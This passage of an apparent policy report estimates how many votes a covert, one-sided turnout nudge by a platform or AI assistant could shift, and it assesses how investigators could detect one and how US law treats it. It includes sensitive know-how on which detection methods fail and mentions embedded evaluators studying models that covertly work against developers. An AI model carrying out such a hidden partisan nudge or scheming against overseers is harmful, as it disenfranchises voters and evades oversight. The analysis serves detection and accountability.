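| Effect on turnout | 0.06 to 0.72 points | 840 to 10,080 |
| Share favouring the intended side (q) | 0.67 to 0.95 | 2,650 to 7,020 |
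| AI improvement in message and timing | 1.0 to 1.3 | 5,460 to 7,100 |
| Indirect votes per direct vote | 0 to 4.7 | 5,460 to 16,380 |

Votes through friends have the widest range and the weakest evidence, so anyone who quotes a total that includes them should also give the direct figure. The effect on turnout has the second-widest range, which comes entirely from statistical uncertainty in the 2010 experiment, so a better trial of an ordinary reminder would improve the forecast more than any further study of AI optimization. The AI improvement has the narrowest range of the five.

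Net votes are more sensitive to q than to the number of people reminded. If q is 10% lower, at 0.765 instead of 0.85, the platform loses 24% of its net votes, compared with 10% if it reminds 10% fewer people.

The other scenarios are uncertain for different reasons. The distraction result could be anywhere from zero to 14,000, depending on how strongly we assume a personal feed distracts people compared with a fiesta. The conversation result depends mainly on how many people have a conversation. The text-message result probably depends most on how many supporters' phone numbers the campaign holds, since the effect of texts is fairly well established for a general election.

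### Why the scenarios can't be added together

The five results in the first table add up to about 30,000 net votes, or 0.75 points of the vote, but that total is not a valid estimate of what an all-out effort could achieve.

Most of the supporters the campaign texts also get the platform's reminder, and each person can add only one vote. In Georgia's 2018 run-off, a second text added only 46% as much turnout as the first. If a text's effect shrinks by the same proportion for someone who has already seen the platform's reminder, and all 1.5 million text recipients have seen it, the texts would add about 1,400 net votes instead of 3,000. The two programmes together would then gain about 6,800 net votes, compared with 8,460 if their separate effects were simply added.

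The figure for texts is also a central estimate, while the one for adverts is an upper bound and the one for distraction is a stress test. Their sum would be right only if all of the high assumptions held at once, which is far less likely than any one of them holding.

An operator could use phone lists, a social media feed and an AI assistant together only if several companies cooperated in secret, or if it owned both a platform and an assistant, as Meta does.

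### What reduces the total

A rival party can cancel the first party's gain by texting 1.5 million of its own supporters, if they respond equally well. If it can text only a million, the first party keeps 1,000 of its 3,000 net votes. Although a rival can't put a banner in the platform's feed, it can text the people the platform left out. At 0.002 net votes per text, cancelling the platform's 5,460 net votes would take about 2.7 million texts and $600,000. A statewide campaign could afford this, but it would need phone numbers for nearly three-quarters of its supporters and a reason to think it was behind.

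Misclassified voters can reduce the gain by more than a list's average accuracy implies, because the people who respond may be the hardest to classify. If q is 0.85 for the platform's whole list but 0.7 for the people who respond, the gain is 3,120 rather than 5,460.

Public exposure before the polls closed could wipe out the gain. If the 2 million people on the other side learned that a platform had deliberately left them out, and their annoyance raised their turnout by 0.39 points, the two effects would cancel exactly. No trial has measured such a backlash, so this is a break-even figure rather than a prediction, but 0.39 points would be a small reaction to a very big news story. Exposure after the election would not undo the votes. The section on detection discusses whether anyone would notice in time.

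### Comparing the results with real margins

Raw vote margins are misleading here because larger electorates have more people to nudge. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, an unofficial tally, lists margins of 5,581 votes in a Texas House district and 151,877 votes in the race for Florida attorney general, both just under 2% of the vote.

The comparisons below use percentage points because the number of votes a scenario shifts depends on the size of the electorate. Gooding (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that Peltola won by 12,521 votes. About 288,000 people voted, so her margin was over 4 points. The distraction scenario moves the margin by 0.35 points, or about 1,000 votes in a state that size. The scenario's 14,000 net votes assume a larger electorate, so comparing them directly with Peltola's margin would overstate the effect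 in Alaska.

Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes, about 0.01% of the nearly 6 million cast in the state. Any of the five scenarios, including the conversations, would have been enough to overturn that margin.

No election since then has been as close. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin by 22,748 votes, or 0.76 points, more than twice the shift in the distraction stress test. She would also have needed Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the presidency. In 2020, Donald Trump would have needed Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin just to tie in the Electoral College. He lost them by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 points, so the shift in the distraction stress test would have been large enough to close the margin in the first two but not in Wisconsin. In 2024, Kamala Harris would have needed Wisconsin, which she lost by 29,397 votes (0.9 points), Michigan, by 80,103 (1.4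 points), and Pennsylvania, by 120,266 (1.7 points). Those margins are well above the shift in any of the five scenarios.

Hoodline's *Secret 2016 Web Ads May Have Tanked Wisconsin Turnout, Study Says* (2026) presents Wisconsin as a state where suppression adverts might have mattered in 2016. Even if the adverts caused the entire 1.86-point difference in the 2016 Facebook study, they would have had to reach about 1.22 million Clinton supporters in the state to reduce her vote by 22,748. About 1.38 million people voted for her there, so the adverts would have needed to reach nearly all of her supporters and hardly anyone else.

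**The 2026 midterms.** These are some of the closest congressional races of November, in order of percentage margin:

| Contest | Winner's party | Margin in votes | Margin in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota 1st | Democratic | 317 | 0.10 |
| North Carolina 3rd | Democratic | 258 | 0.11 |
| North Carolina 5th | Democratic | 330 | 0.12 |
| Florida 7th | Republican | 1,631 | 0.50 |
| North Carolina 7th | Republican | 2,270 | 0.70 |
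| Florida 26th | Republican | 1,704 | 0.74 |
| Mississippi Senate | Democratic | 8,031 | 0.83 |
| Colorado 4th | Democratic | 3,525 | 0.92 |
| South Carolina 2nd | Republican | 2,926 | 0.99 |

The Minnesota figure is the recount result that *Morning Digest* (Nir and Singer, 2026) reported on 4 December. The state had certified a lead of 322 votes before the recount, according to CBS News' *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*. The figures for Mississippi, Colorado and North Carolina's 3rd and 5th districts are from *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* (Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson, 2026), which used the count as of 24 November. The rest are unofficial totals from The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*.

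The platform reminder, worth 0.14 points, would have exceeded the margin in the three closest House races. The texts, worth 0.08 points, would have fallen just short in all three, though counting their effect on housemates would bring them level with the Minnesota margin. No Senate race was close enough for these effects to change the result. *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026) described Mississippi's as the narrowest of the year, and its final margin was more than twice the shift in the distraction stress test.

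| Scenario | House races, 2026 (of 435) | Senate races, 2026 (of 35) | Presidential elections, 2000–2024 (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | None known | 0 | 1 |
| Platform reminder | At least 3 (0.7%) | 0 | 1 |
| Adverts, at the ceiling | At least 3 (0.7%) | 0 | 1 |
| Distraction, stress test | At least 3 (0.7%) | 0 | 1 |
| AI conversations | None known | 0 | 1 |

With more realistic support scores, the adverts would have an effect of only 0.05 points, and distraction, at its central estimate, would have an effect of 0.04 points. Both would drop out of the House column.

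Other years have also had a few House races this close. Six votes decided Iowa's 2nd district in 2020, and 187 decided California's 13th in 2024. But changing control of the House is much harder than changing the result in one seat. In 2024 Republicans won 220 seats to 215, so Democrats needed three more for a majority, and the third-closest Republican win was by about 1 point. In 2026 Democrats won at least 260 seats, so losing the three closest would not have changed control of the House.

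Smaller contests can be even closer. Four candidates won New Hampshire House seats by a single vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). In a district where 1,500 people vote, the platform reminder's 0.14 points amounts to about two votes. Messages may also work better in such low-profile contests, so these could well be the races a hidden nudge is most likely to change.

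A tiny lead isn't secure, though. According to Higham, the lead in New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race changed hands during recounts and ended at two votes. After a challenge in the Senate, the state held a new election, and the candidate who had been two votes behind won by 27,000.

### Why an operator has to guess

These comparisons all use hindsight. An operator has to act before the votes are in, and even the best forecasts can't identify a race that will end within 0.14 points.

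Suppose forecasters expect an exact tie, and the final margin typically differs from their forecast by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The reminder changes the result only if the operator's side would otherwise have lost by less than 0.14 points. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 0.14 × 0.4 ÷ 5, or 1.1%. The operator would have to send the reminder in about 90 such races, on average, to change one result.

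There are fewer than 90 such races. According to News From The States' *Where are the tightest races for US House control right now?* (2026), just 16 House races were rated as toss-ups by at least two of three prominent analysts on 29 October. If all 16 had been exact ties in the forecasts, a platform that secretly reminded one side's supporters in every one would have changed 0.17 seats on average, or about one seat in every six elections like this.

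Most of the closest races of 2026 were in districts that forecasters had expected one party to win. On the eve of the election, the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all rated Minnesota's 1st as leaning Republican, North Carolina's 3rd as likely Republican, and North Carolina's 5th as likely or safe Republican. In South Carolina's 2nd, which all three considered safe, the Democrat raised only $29,039 and lost by less than a point. Michigan's 4th, which Cook rated a toss-up, was decided by 1.8 points, about five times the shift possible under the distraction stress test. Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points, and a swing that large changes which seats are close.

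In North Carolina's 3rd District, the Republican incumbent, Greg Murphy, led narrowly on election night but fell behind a week later as officials counted provisional ballots, according to *Raymond Smith Upsets Greg Murphy in U.S. House Race* (Anderson, 2026).

Louisiana will hold two run-offs for House seats on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Run-offs remove part of the guesswork, because an operator knows where to concentrate and has the November results as a guide, but it still can't know whether the margin will be 300 votes or 30,000. Texts may also work better in a run-off, as they did in Georgia in 2018.

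A platform that pays nothing per reminder could favour one side's supporters in every district, so it wouldn't need to guess which races will be close. But this would change the result only where that side was about to lose very narrowly. Democrats won all three of the closest House races in 2026, so a platform that secretly favoured Republicans would have changed at most three of those results, and one that favoured Democrats would have changed none. Even changing three would have required treating tens of millions of people differently according to their politics.

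## Detecting a hidden turnout campaign

An investigator who suspects a hidden campaign needs to establish whether the sender treated one side's supporters differently and whether that changed who voted. Unequal treatment is far easier to detect. If a platform shows a reminder to 60% of one side's supporters and 40% of the other's, comparing about 100 people on each side will usually reveal the difference. Measuring the reminder's effect on turnout takes hundreds of thousands of people. The figures below use the 2.8 rule and assume 50% turnout.

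| What the investigator wants to detect | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| A reminder that 60% of one side and 40% of the other saw | About 100 |
| A reminder that 55% of one side and 45% of the other saw | About 400 |
| A 0.39-point effect on turnout, knowing who saw the reminder | 258,000 |
| The same effect, guessing who saw it from modelled party | 2.2 million |
| A 0.1-point effect, such as the central estimate for distraction | 3.9 million |

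Anyone can use the weakest methods, while the strongest needs records that only the company holds.

### Official results

Official results are almost useless for detecting a hidden turnout campaign, even though they are free and complete. The platform reminder in the invented state moved the margin by 0.14 points. Wisconsin's presidential margin swung by about 1.4 points between 2016 and 2020, from 0.76 for Trump to 0.6 for Biden, and then by 1.5 points to 0.9 for Trump in 2024. An observer who saw a 1.5-point swing could not tell whether it would have been 1.36 or 1.64 points without a nudge.

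Comparing many counties doesn't help enough to detect a campaign. Suppose a platform sends reminders in some counties and not in others, and assume, probably generously, that a county's margin typically moves by 3 points between elections for purely local reasons. Detecting a shift of 0.14 points would take about 7,200 counties in each group, but the United States has just over 3,000 in total. If the platform sent reminders everywhere, there would be no counties without them to use for comparison.

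Election results are more useful for detecting a crude local attack. Cornwall and Kessler could use polling-station results to study the Canadian robocalls because they knew which ridings had complaints and were looking for a fall in turnout of about 3 percentage points.

### Voter files

Campaigns and researchers can get voter files in most states, and journalists often can too. But the files don't show who saw a nudge, so an outsider has to guess who did, perhaps from each person's modelled party affiliation.

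Suppose a platform reminds everyone on one side to vote and nobody on the other, and the party modelled in the voter file is right 67% of the time, as Igielnik and colleagues found. Then 67% of the people the file places on the favoured side saw the reminder, and so did 33% of those it places on the other. The 0.39-point effect would appear as a turnout gap of 0.13 points between the two groups.

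The voter files of a few large states contain enough people to detect a gap of 0.13 points. But Democrats and Republicans vote at different rates anyway, and the difference changes with the candidates, the issues and how hard each campaign works. A gap that small could be statistically significant and still have many possible causes besides a hidden campaign.

A leak would make a hidden campaign easier to detect. If an insider revealed that the system reminded everyone with a support score above 60, an analyst could compare turnout among people who scored 61 and people who scored 59, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. The analyst would need the sender's own scores, though. States also take weeks or months to record who voted, so voter files can support an inquiry but come too late to stop the campaign.

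### Advert libraries

Several platforms publish searchable libraries of the political adverts they have run. An entry usually gives the sponsor, a spending range, and a rough breakdown of the audience by age, sex and region. These libraries are a good way to find adverts that discourage voting when the campaign behind them follows the rules.

An advert library usually doesn't reveal which list of names the advertiser uploaded, so an advert aimed at one side's occasional voters in Ohio may look like one aimed at the whole state. Libraries also depend on sponsors declaring their adverts or on the platform catching those who don't. The sponsors of the 2016 suppression adverts hadn't reported their spending, so they were unlikely to have declared the adverts. Zittrain's reminder would never appear in a library, because a platform's own notice isn't an advert. Texts and chatbot conversations wouldn't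 appear either.

### Volunteer panels

A panel shows what real people see. Its members install software that copies content from their screens to the researchers, as Kim and colleagues' browser tool did with adverts. The researchers also survey the members about their politics, so within hours they can compare what people on each side are seeing. Universities, newsrooms and non-profits can all run panels, but they have to recruit members before the election.

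Software in a desktop browser can't record what appears inside phone apps, so it misses a lot of what people look at. Small target groups are also hard to detect. If a sender targets 5% of one side's supporters, a panel with 350 of those supporters will include only about 18 of the people targeted. The most serious weakness is that liberals and conservatives also differ in age, in where they live and perhaps in which browser they use, so a reminder that depends on any of these can look partisan.

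### The dispute over Google's vote reminders

The best-known claim that a company sent selective voting reminders comes from Robert Epstein, a psychologist who runs a non-profit institute in California. He had warned in Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall* that Facebook could remind only one side to vote and "leave no paper trail". In 2020 he recruited a panel of 733 people in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina and recorded what appeared on their computers.

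Epstein reported that from 26 to 29 October, only the liberal members got vote reminders on Google's home page. From midnight on the 29th until the end of Election Day, all the members got them. He believes Google changed course because he had emailed his findings to a New York Post reporter, whose messages he thought Google could read. His account appears in a letter to Google from three Republican senators, which Senator Ron Johnson's office reproduced in *Senators Ask Google CEO to Explain Apparent Election-Related Disparities*.

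Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told the Senate that the company doesn't alter products to promote a political viewpoint. In March 2021, Google told Republican members of a House committee that political viewpoint "is not a factor in our algorithm" (Google, 2021). That answer concerns how Search ranks pages, not who sees a reminder on the home page.

Epstein's letter doesn't give the numbers needed to judge the claim, such as how many liberals saw the reminder and how many conservatives opened the home page during those four days. If half of the members who opened the page were liberal and only five people saw a reminder, all five would be liberal by chance one time in 32. If fifty people saw it and all were liberal, chance could not plausibly explain the pattern.

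There are other innocent explanations. The gap began on the day the monitoring system became fully operational, when faults are most likely. Google also ran more than 600,000 experiments on Search in 2020, and some of them presumably showed different things to different users. If the company introduced the reminder gradually, by state or by browser, it might have reached liberals on the panel first and everyone shortly before the election, regardless of who had emailed whom. The claim is therefore neither proven nor refuted. Google's records of who got the reminder could settle the question, if the company kept them.

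Epstein's vote estimates are weaker than his observations. In 2024 he said that Google was sending registration reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans (Creighton, 2024, *Leading internet expert Robert Epstein believes Google meddles in Australian politics*). He added that an election-day reminder could easily give one candidate 450,000 more votes than the other. That is more than the total of 340,000 direct and indirect votes that Bond and colleagues credited to Facebook's 2010 message.

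An earlier projection drew similar doubts. Epstein calculated from 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 people to vote Democratic in three California districts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). Pichai had already told a House hearing that Google found Epstein's methodology flawed. Several academics who doubted Epstein's conclusions still agreed with him that outsiders know too little about what platforms show people, and he is surely right about that.

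### Test accounts

Researchers can create test accounts that differ only in their politics and check them from the same place at the same time. This removes most of the other differences between real people, so if the accounts repeatedly see different things, politics is the likely cause. The main weakness is that new accounts have no friends or long history of behaviour. A system that relies on such data may treat all the test accounts alike, and the audit will then wrongly find nothing.

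Careless comparisons also produce false alarms. On Election Day in 2024, a video on X showed that a Google search for Harris brought up a "Where to vote" panel with a map, while a search for Trump did not. The post had more than 52.3 million views within a day, according to Logically Facts. Google explained that the panel appeared because Harris is also a county in Texas. It appeared for Vance, Trump's running mate, for the same reason, so a search for his name would have shown that party wasn't the cause. Google fixed the panel, Fortune (2024) reported.

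Timing can mislead researchers too. States United tested Google's AI answers in a private browser window and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Private-window answers from 28 to 30 January 2026 averaged 224.5 words, while all 79 answers to the sceptic account were bare lists of links. That comparison alone can't show that Google gives sceptics less help, because Google changed the format of its election answers on about 2 February, when testing of the sceptic account began, and many private-window answers shrank to lists as well. On a few later days the private window went back to full summaries, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the profile from that of the date.

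### Tests of chatbots before the midterms

Most tests of chatbots in 2026 checked whether they give voters correct information. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 12% were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter would need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

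Other groups found quite different error rates. States United found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers from Google and ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and none in early 2026, though ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39% of its answers. Forum AI found at least one error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The groups asked different questions and graded the answers differently. For example, De la Fuente and colleagues chose states because they had recent rule changes or past controversies, while Forum AI asked about the news. In a 2024 test described by PBS, participants rated more than half of the answers from five older models as inaccurate.

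These error rates are not evidence for or against a hidden nudge. De la Fuente and colleagues gave the models no user history, so a chatbot that misled only one party's supporters could not have identified them and would have passed the test. They also queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

They also asked each question only once, although a model can answer the same question differently if asked again. With 150 English answers per model, the smallest detectable gap between two good models is about 11 points. GPT-5.5's 89% accuracy is therefore clearly better than Muse Spark's 61%, but not clearly better than Gemini's 84%.

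The models did worse in Spanish than in English, which is the finding most relevant to differential turnout. Only 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, and 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or wrong. Probably nobody intended this unequal treatment, and it would keep few people from voting. If 5% of a million Spanish-speaking voters asked a chatbot about voting, about 3,000 more of them would get a bad answer than if they had asked in English. At the central estimate that false information lowers turnout by 1 percentage point, about 30 of those 3,000 would stay home as a result.

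In tests, models were better at rejecting false claims than at refusing to produce fake material. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions built on false claims, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. But Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article about tests in which several chatbots produced fake government documents and realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Even a perfect safeguard against fakes wouldn't stop a sender from using a model to write true reminders for only one side's voters.

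### Company logs

A company's records can show who saw which messages and, once matched to voter files, whether those messages changed turnout. If the people who saw a reminder and those who didn't differ only by chance, detecting a 0.39-point effect requires 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.0039)², or about 258,000, people in each group. Adjusting for past voting could halve that to about 129,000. Large platforms have enough users in most states for samples this large and could match them to voter files, as Facebook did in 2010.

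To measure the effect of a hidden campaign, an investigator has to find people who missed the reminder by chance, like the control group in an experiment. This is difficult. If the company reminded everyone on one side and no one on the other, there is no such group, and comparing Democrats with Republicans has the same flaw as it does with voter files alone. The investigator can look for accidents that kept the reminder from some people, such as an outage or a slow rollout, or for random tests the company was running anyway. Without those, the best approach is to work out from the logs how unequal the delivery was and multiply that difference by the effect measured in an earlier experiment.

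Company staff can use these records at any time, while outsiders need the company's consent, a legal right to the data, or a whistleblower. The method fails if the company has deleted the logs or recorded clicks but not what appeared on people's screens.

### Why logs prove little about intent

Suppose a platform sets its ranking system to put the item most likely to get a click at the top of the feed. On election day, that item is either a voting reminder or a video. One side's supporters have clicked on more reminders in the past, perhaps because they are older, so the system shows the reminder to 80% of them and to only 40% of the other side's supporters.

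If each side has 2 million likely supporters on the platform, an effect of 0.39 points and a q of 0.85 give the first side about 2,200 net votes, or 40% of what the deliberate version gained in the invented state. The first side gains these votes even though nobody chose to favor it, and the logs contain no mention of party.

But an operator who wanted this outcome could have chosen clicks as the goal, knowing what would happen, and the logs would be identical. An investigator could rerun the system without the data on users' political interests, but that might not settle the matter, because age, location and friendships reveal much of the same information.

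What people at the company knew would be better evidence of intent. Staff may have seen test results broken down by party, or warned their managers about a gap. If the managers then left the system as it was, the company can no longer call the gap an accident. Investigators therefore need the internal messages and experiment reports as well as the delivery logs.

### What AI makes harder and easier

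Conversations with an assistant are private, and each one is different. A liberal voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options before it advised her on the Los Angeles mayoral race. A conservative would rightly have got different advice, so her transcript alone can't show whether the assistant is even-handed. An investigator would need to compare many conversations that differ only in the user's politics. If an assistant told 95% of one side's users where to vote and 85% of the other's, about 140 conversations on each side would usually be enough to detect the gap.

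A hidden campaign is in some ways easier to investigate when it is run through an AI system rather than by people. A campaign manager can give an order by phone and leave no record, but an AI system usually works from written instructions that the company can store with the exact version of the model. In the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, users became only slightly more suspicious over eight weeks, but anyone who read the assistant's instructions would have found the campaign within minutes. An investigator can also test the same model in thousands of invented conversations, which would be impossible with a human canvasser.

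A replay's accuracy depends on what the company saved. The Higher Ground Institute (2026), which supports the use of AI in left-leaning campaigns, reports that people who monitored chatbots during California's June primary found that models with web search picked up breaking news within hours. A replay a month later could therefore give different answers unless the company had also kept the pages the model retrieved. Training can also give a model a tendency that isn't in its instructions. Inspecting the instructions would then miss the problem, and only test conversations could reveal it.

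### Whether the evaluators inside AI companies cover elections

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators may have more access to the relevant records than any election researcher has had, but none of their announced assignments is about elections.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. With that access, METR could perhaps examine election features. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

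OpenAI's arrangement, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. The company's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limits the first assessments to alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Voting information appears in the public product, which is a different place to look. The four groups have these tasks:

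- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and plans to test its monitoring systems.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, starting in early December, a month after the midterms. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

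Apollo's work comes closest to this subject. It could help reveal a model that interfered with an election on its own initiative. It would probably miss a company that told its model to favour one side, because the model would be following its developer's instructions.

Publication rules could also make a finding useless. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but in late October it could hold back news of a partisan gap until after the vote. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

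The companies could let the same evaluators inspect voting features and their delivery records in the two months before a general election, and immediately publish any partisan gap they find. This wouldn't require a new institution.

### A minimum monitoring plan

| | Companies | Outside researchers | Election officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Save the instructions, model version and audience rule for every voting feature | Recruit at least 400 panel members on each side, set up matched test accounts, and publish in advance what gap will count | Publish correct dates, places and rules in a form that researchers can check answers against |
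| During | Record every reminder that appears on a screen, including those nobody clicks | Check all accounts at the same times, noting state, device, browser and language, and repeat each chatbot question many times with different stated politics | Log complaints about false voting information, with the message and the time |
| After | Keep all records, including internal test results, until voter files are complete and any legal challenge is over | Publish the results even if there is no gap, and match logs to voter files where the company allows it | Release updated voter files quickly |

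Complaints will mostly turn up false information, so the panel and the test accounts have to find selective reminders.

Any of these findings should trigger an inquiry:

- Matched accounts or panel members on the two sides differ by 10 points or more in how often they see voting information, and a second team finds the same gap among people with the same state, device and language.
- An instruction, setting or audience rule makes voting information depend on users' politics. One example is enough.
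- Staff knew of a partisan gap and the company left it in place.
- A chatbot or feed repeatedly gives voters a wrong date, place or eligibility rule. Here the company should correct the error first and investigate afterwards.

The 10-point threshold is a judgement based on how many votes such a gap could shift. In the invented state, with 2 million likely supporters on each side, a 10-point gap would mean 200,000 more reminders for one side. If reminders raise recipients' turnout by 0.39 points and q is 0.85, those would produce about 546 net votes, roughly the margin that decided Florida in 2000. Ten points is also about the smallest gap that a sample of 400 people on each side can reliably detect.

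A surprising result, a turnout gap in a voter file or a single screenshot is a good reason to run the checks and ask the company for an explanation, but it shouldn't trigger an inquiry. Google, for example, explained the Harris panel the same day.

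## Checking the conduct against United States law

American law is strict about threats to voters and covers many lies about how to vote, but it does much less about true messages sent only to one side's supporters. Even where a statute applies, a case can fail for lack of proof of intent, an agreement between several people, or coordination with a candidate.

### Threats

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 is the broadest of the laws on threats. Its text, in govinfo's *Prohibited acts*, forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce any person for voting or attempting to vote", and it also covers failed attempts at intimidation. According to the Brennan Center's *Federal Laws Protecting Against Intimidation and Election Interference*, nobody has to prove that the sender meant to intimidate voters if the behaviour had that effect. A court can order the sender to stop, but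 the section carries no prison sentence.

Two other civil laws require more proof. The Civil Rights Act of 1957, in govinfo's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, covers intimidation only if it is meant to interfere with someone's right to vote. *Voters Strike Back*, a law review article, concludes that a claim under this act also requires a racial motive. The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Section 11(b) of the VRA Protects Voters From Intimidation*, lets people sue those who conspire "by force, intimidation, or threat" to stop them from supporting a federal candidate. A conspiracy takes at least two people, and some courts treat a company and its employees as a single person, which could protect a platform that acted alone.

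Threatening voters is also a federal crime. One statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Criminal penalties*, sets a maximum sentence of five years for anyone who "knowingly and willfully intimidates, threatens, or coerces" people for voting in a federal election. Another, 18 U.S.C. 594, carries up to one year.

Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative operatives, faced legal action under several of these laws over one set of robocalls. In August 2020 they had a recorded message sent to 85,307 phone numbers, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose people to the police, debt collectors and mandatory vaccination. According to the court's decision in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (FindLaw's copy), Wohl suggested targeting Black neighbourhoods. The men paid a Black voice actress $250 and a calling firm $1,000, just over a cent per number.

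A civil rights group and several voters sued that October. Six days after the plaintiffs asked for an order, and six days before the election, a federal judge barred further calls. In 2023 the court held both men liable on every claim, including those under section 11(b), the Klan Act and the 1957 act. The men agreed the next year to pay up to $1.25 million.

The criminal cases led to lighter penalties. In Ohio the men pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud, and their sentence included helping register voters, according to Legal News' *Judge orders men who made fake robocalls to register voters* (2022). They also faced a $5.1 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls. In Michigan they got a year's probation in December 2025, more than five years after the calls, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for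 Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

WEMU's *Men guilty of false political robocalls sentenced to probation* (2025) reported that the Michigan case took so long partly because the men argued that the state's law was too broad and violated the First Amendment. In 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court read the relevant part of the law narrowly, so that for speech like this it covers only intentional falsehoods about voting requirements or procedures, meant to deter or influence voters. A lower court then upheld the charges, and the state's Supreme Court refused to hear another appeal, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal* (2025) announced.

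### False information about how to vote

No federal statute specifically bans telling voters the wrong date or polling place, although members of Congress have repeatedly proposed one since 2007. Prosecutors have instead used section 241 of the federal criminal code, a civil rights law passed after the Civil War. It applies only when at least two "persons" agree to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone exercising a federal right.

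The best-known case is Douglass Mackey's. He had 51,000 Twitter followers under a false name, and just before the 2016 election he posted images suggesting that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. About 5,000 people texted the number shown, and about 98% of them got an automatic reply saying the advert had nothing to do with Clinton's campaign. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, after first telling the judge it couldn't agree, and he was sentenced to seven months in prison.

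In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Posting the images was not by itself a crime under section 241, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey knowingly joined an agreement with others. Their main evidence came from a private Twitter group whose members had discussed similar posts. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 messages concerned the scheme, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that Mackey had seen any of those 12. He hadn't posted in the group for two weeks, and he had found his images on a public message board.

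The ruling does not make it legal to lie about how to vote. The judges assumed, without deciding, that section 241 covers such a scheme, and they didn't rule on free speech. Prosecutors could therefore bring a similar case if they had better evidence of an agreement. Another member of the group, known as Microchip, had pleaded guilty and testified for the government.

Section 241 requires an agreement between people, and AI makes that requirement a bigger weakness in the law. In 2016, Microchip and others discussed how to make the posts believable and when to publish them. One person can now direct software to do that work and run thousands of accounts. Software almost certainly isn't a "person" who can conspire, so someone working alone could reach far more voters than Mackey did without breaking section 241.

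Some state laws do cover people who act alone, whether or not they use AI. Virginia makes it a crime to give a registered voter "false information, knowing the same to be false" about matters such as the date or polling place, if the aim is to impede the person from voting. During the 60 days before an election, Minnesota bans knowingly sending materially false information with the intent to keep someone from voting.

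Both laws require knowledge and intent. If a chatbot gives the wrong election date by mistake, as Meta's Muse Spark did in a test before the midterms, probably no one has broken either law. The same is true if a model misleads voters without being instructed to, unless someone at the company knew and wanted it to happen. Consumer protection law might apply, although it wasn't written to address lost votes.

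### The cloned Biden voice

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer had nearly 10,000 robocalls sent in an AI-generated copy of Joe Biden's voice. The message told Democrats to save their votes for November, as though voting in the primary would use them up. Three separate proceedings followed:

| Proceeding | Result | Main issue |
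| --- | --- | --- |
| FCC investigation | $6 million fine | False caller ID, with intent to defraud and cause harm |
| State criminal trial | Acquittal on all charges | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate |
| Federal civil suit | Judgment against Kramer on all four claims | Voting Rights Act, federal robocall law and two state laws on political calls |

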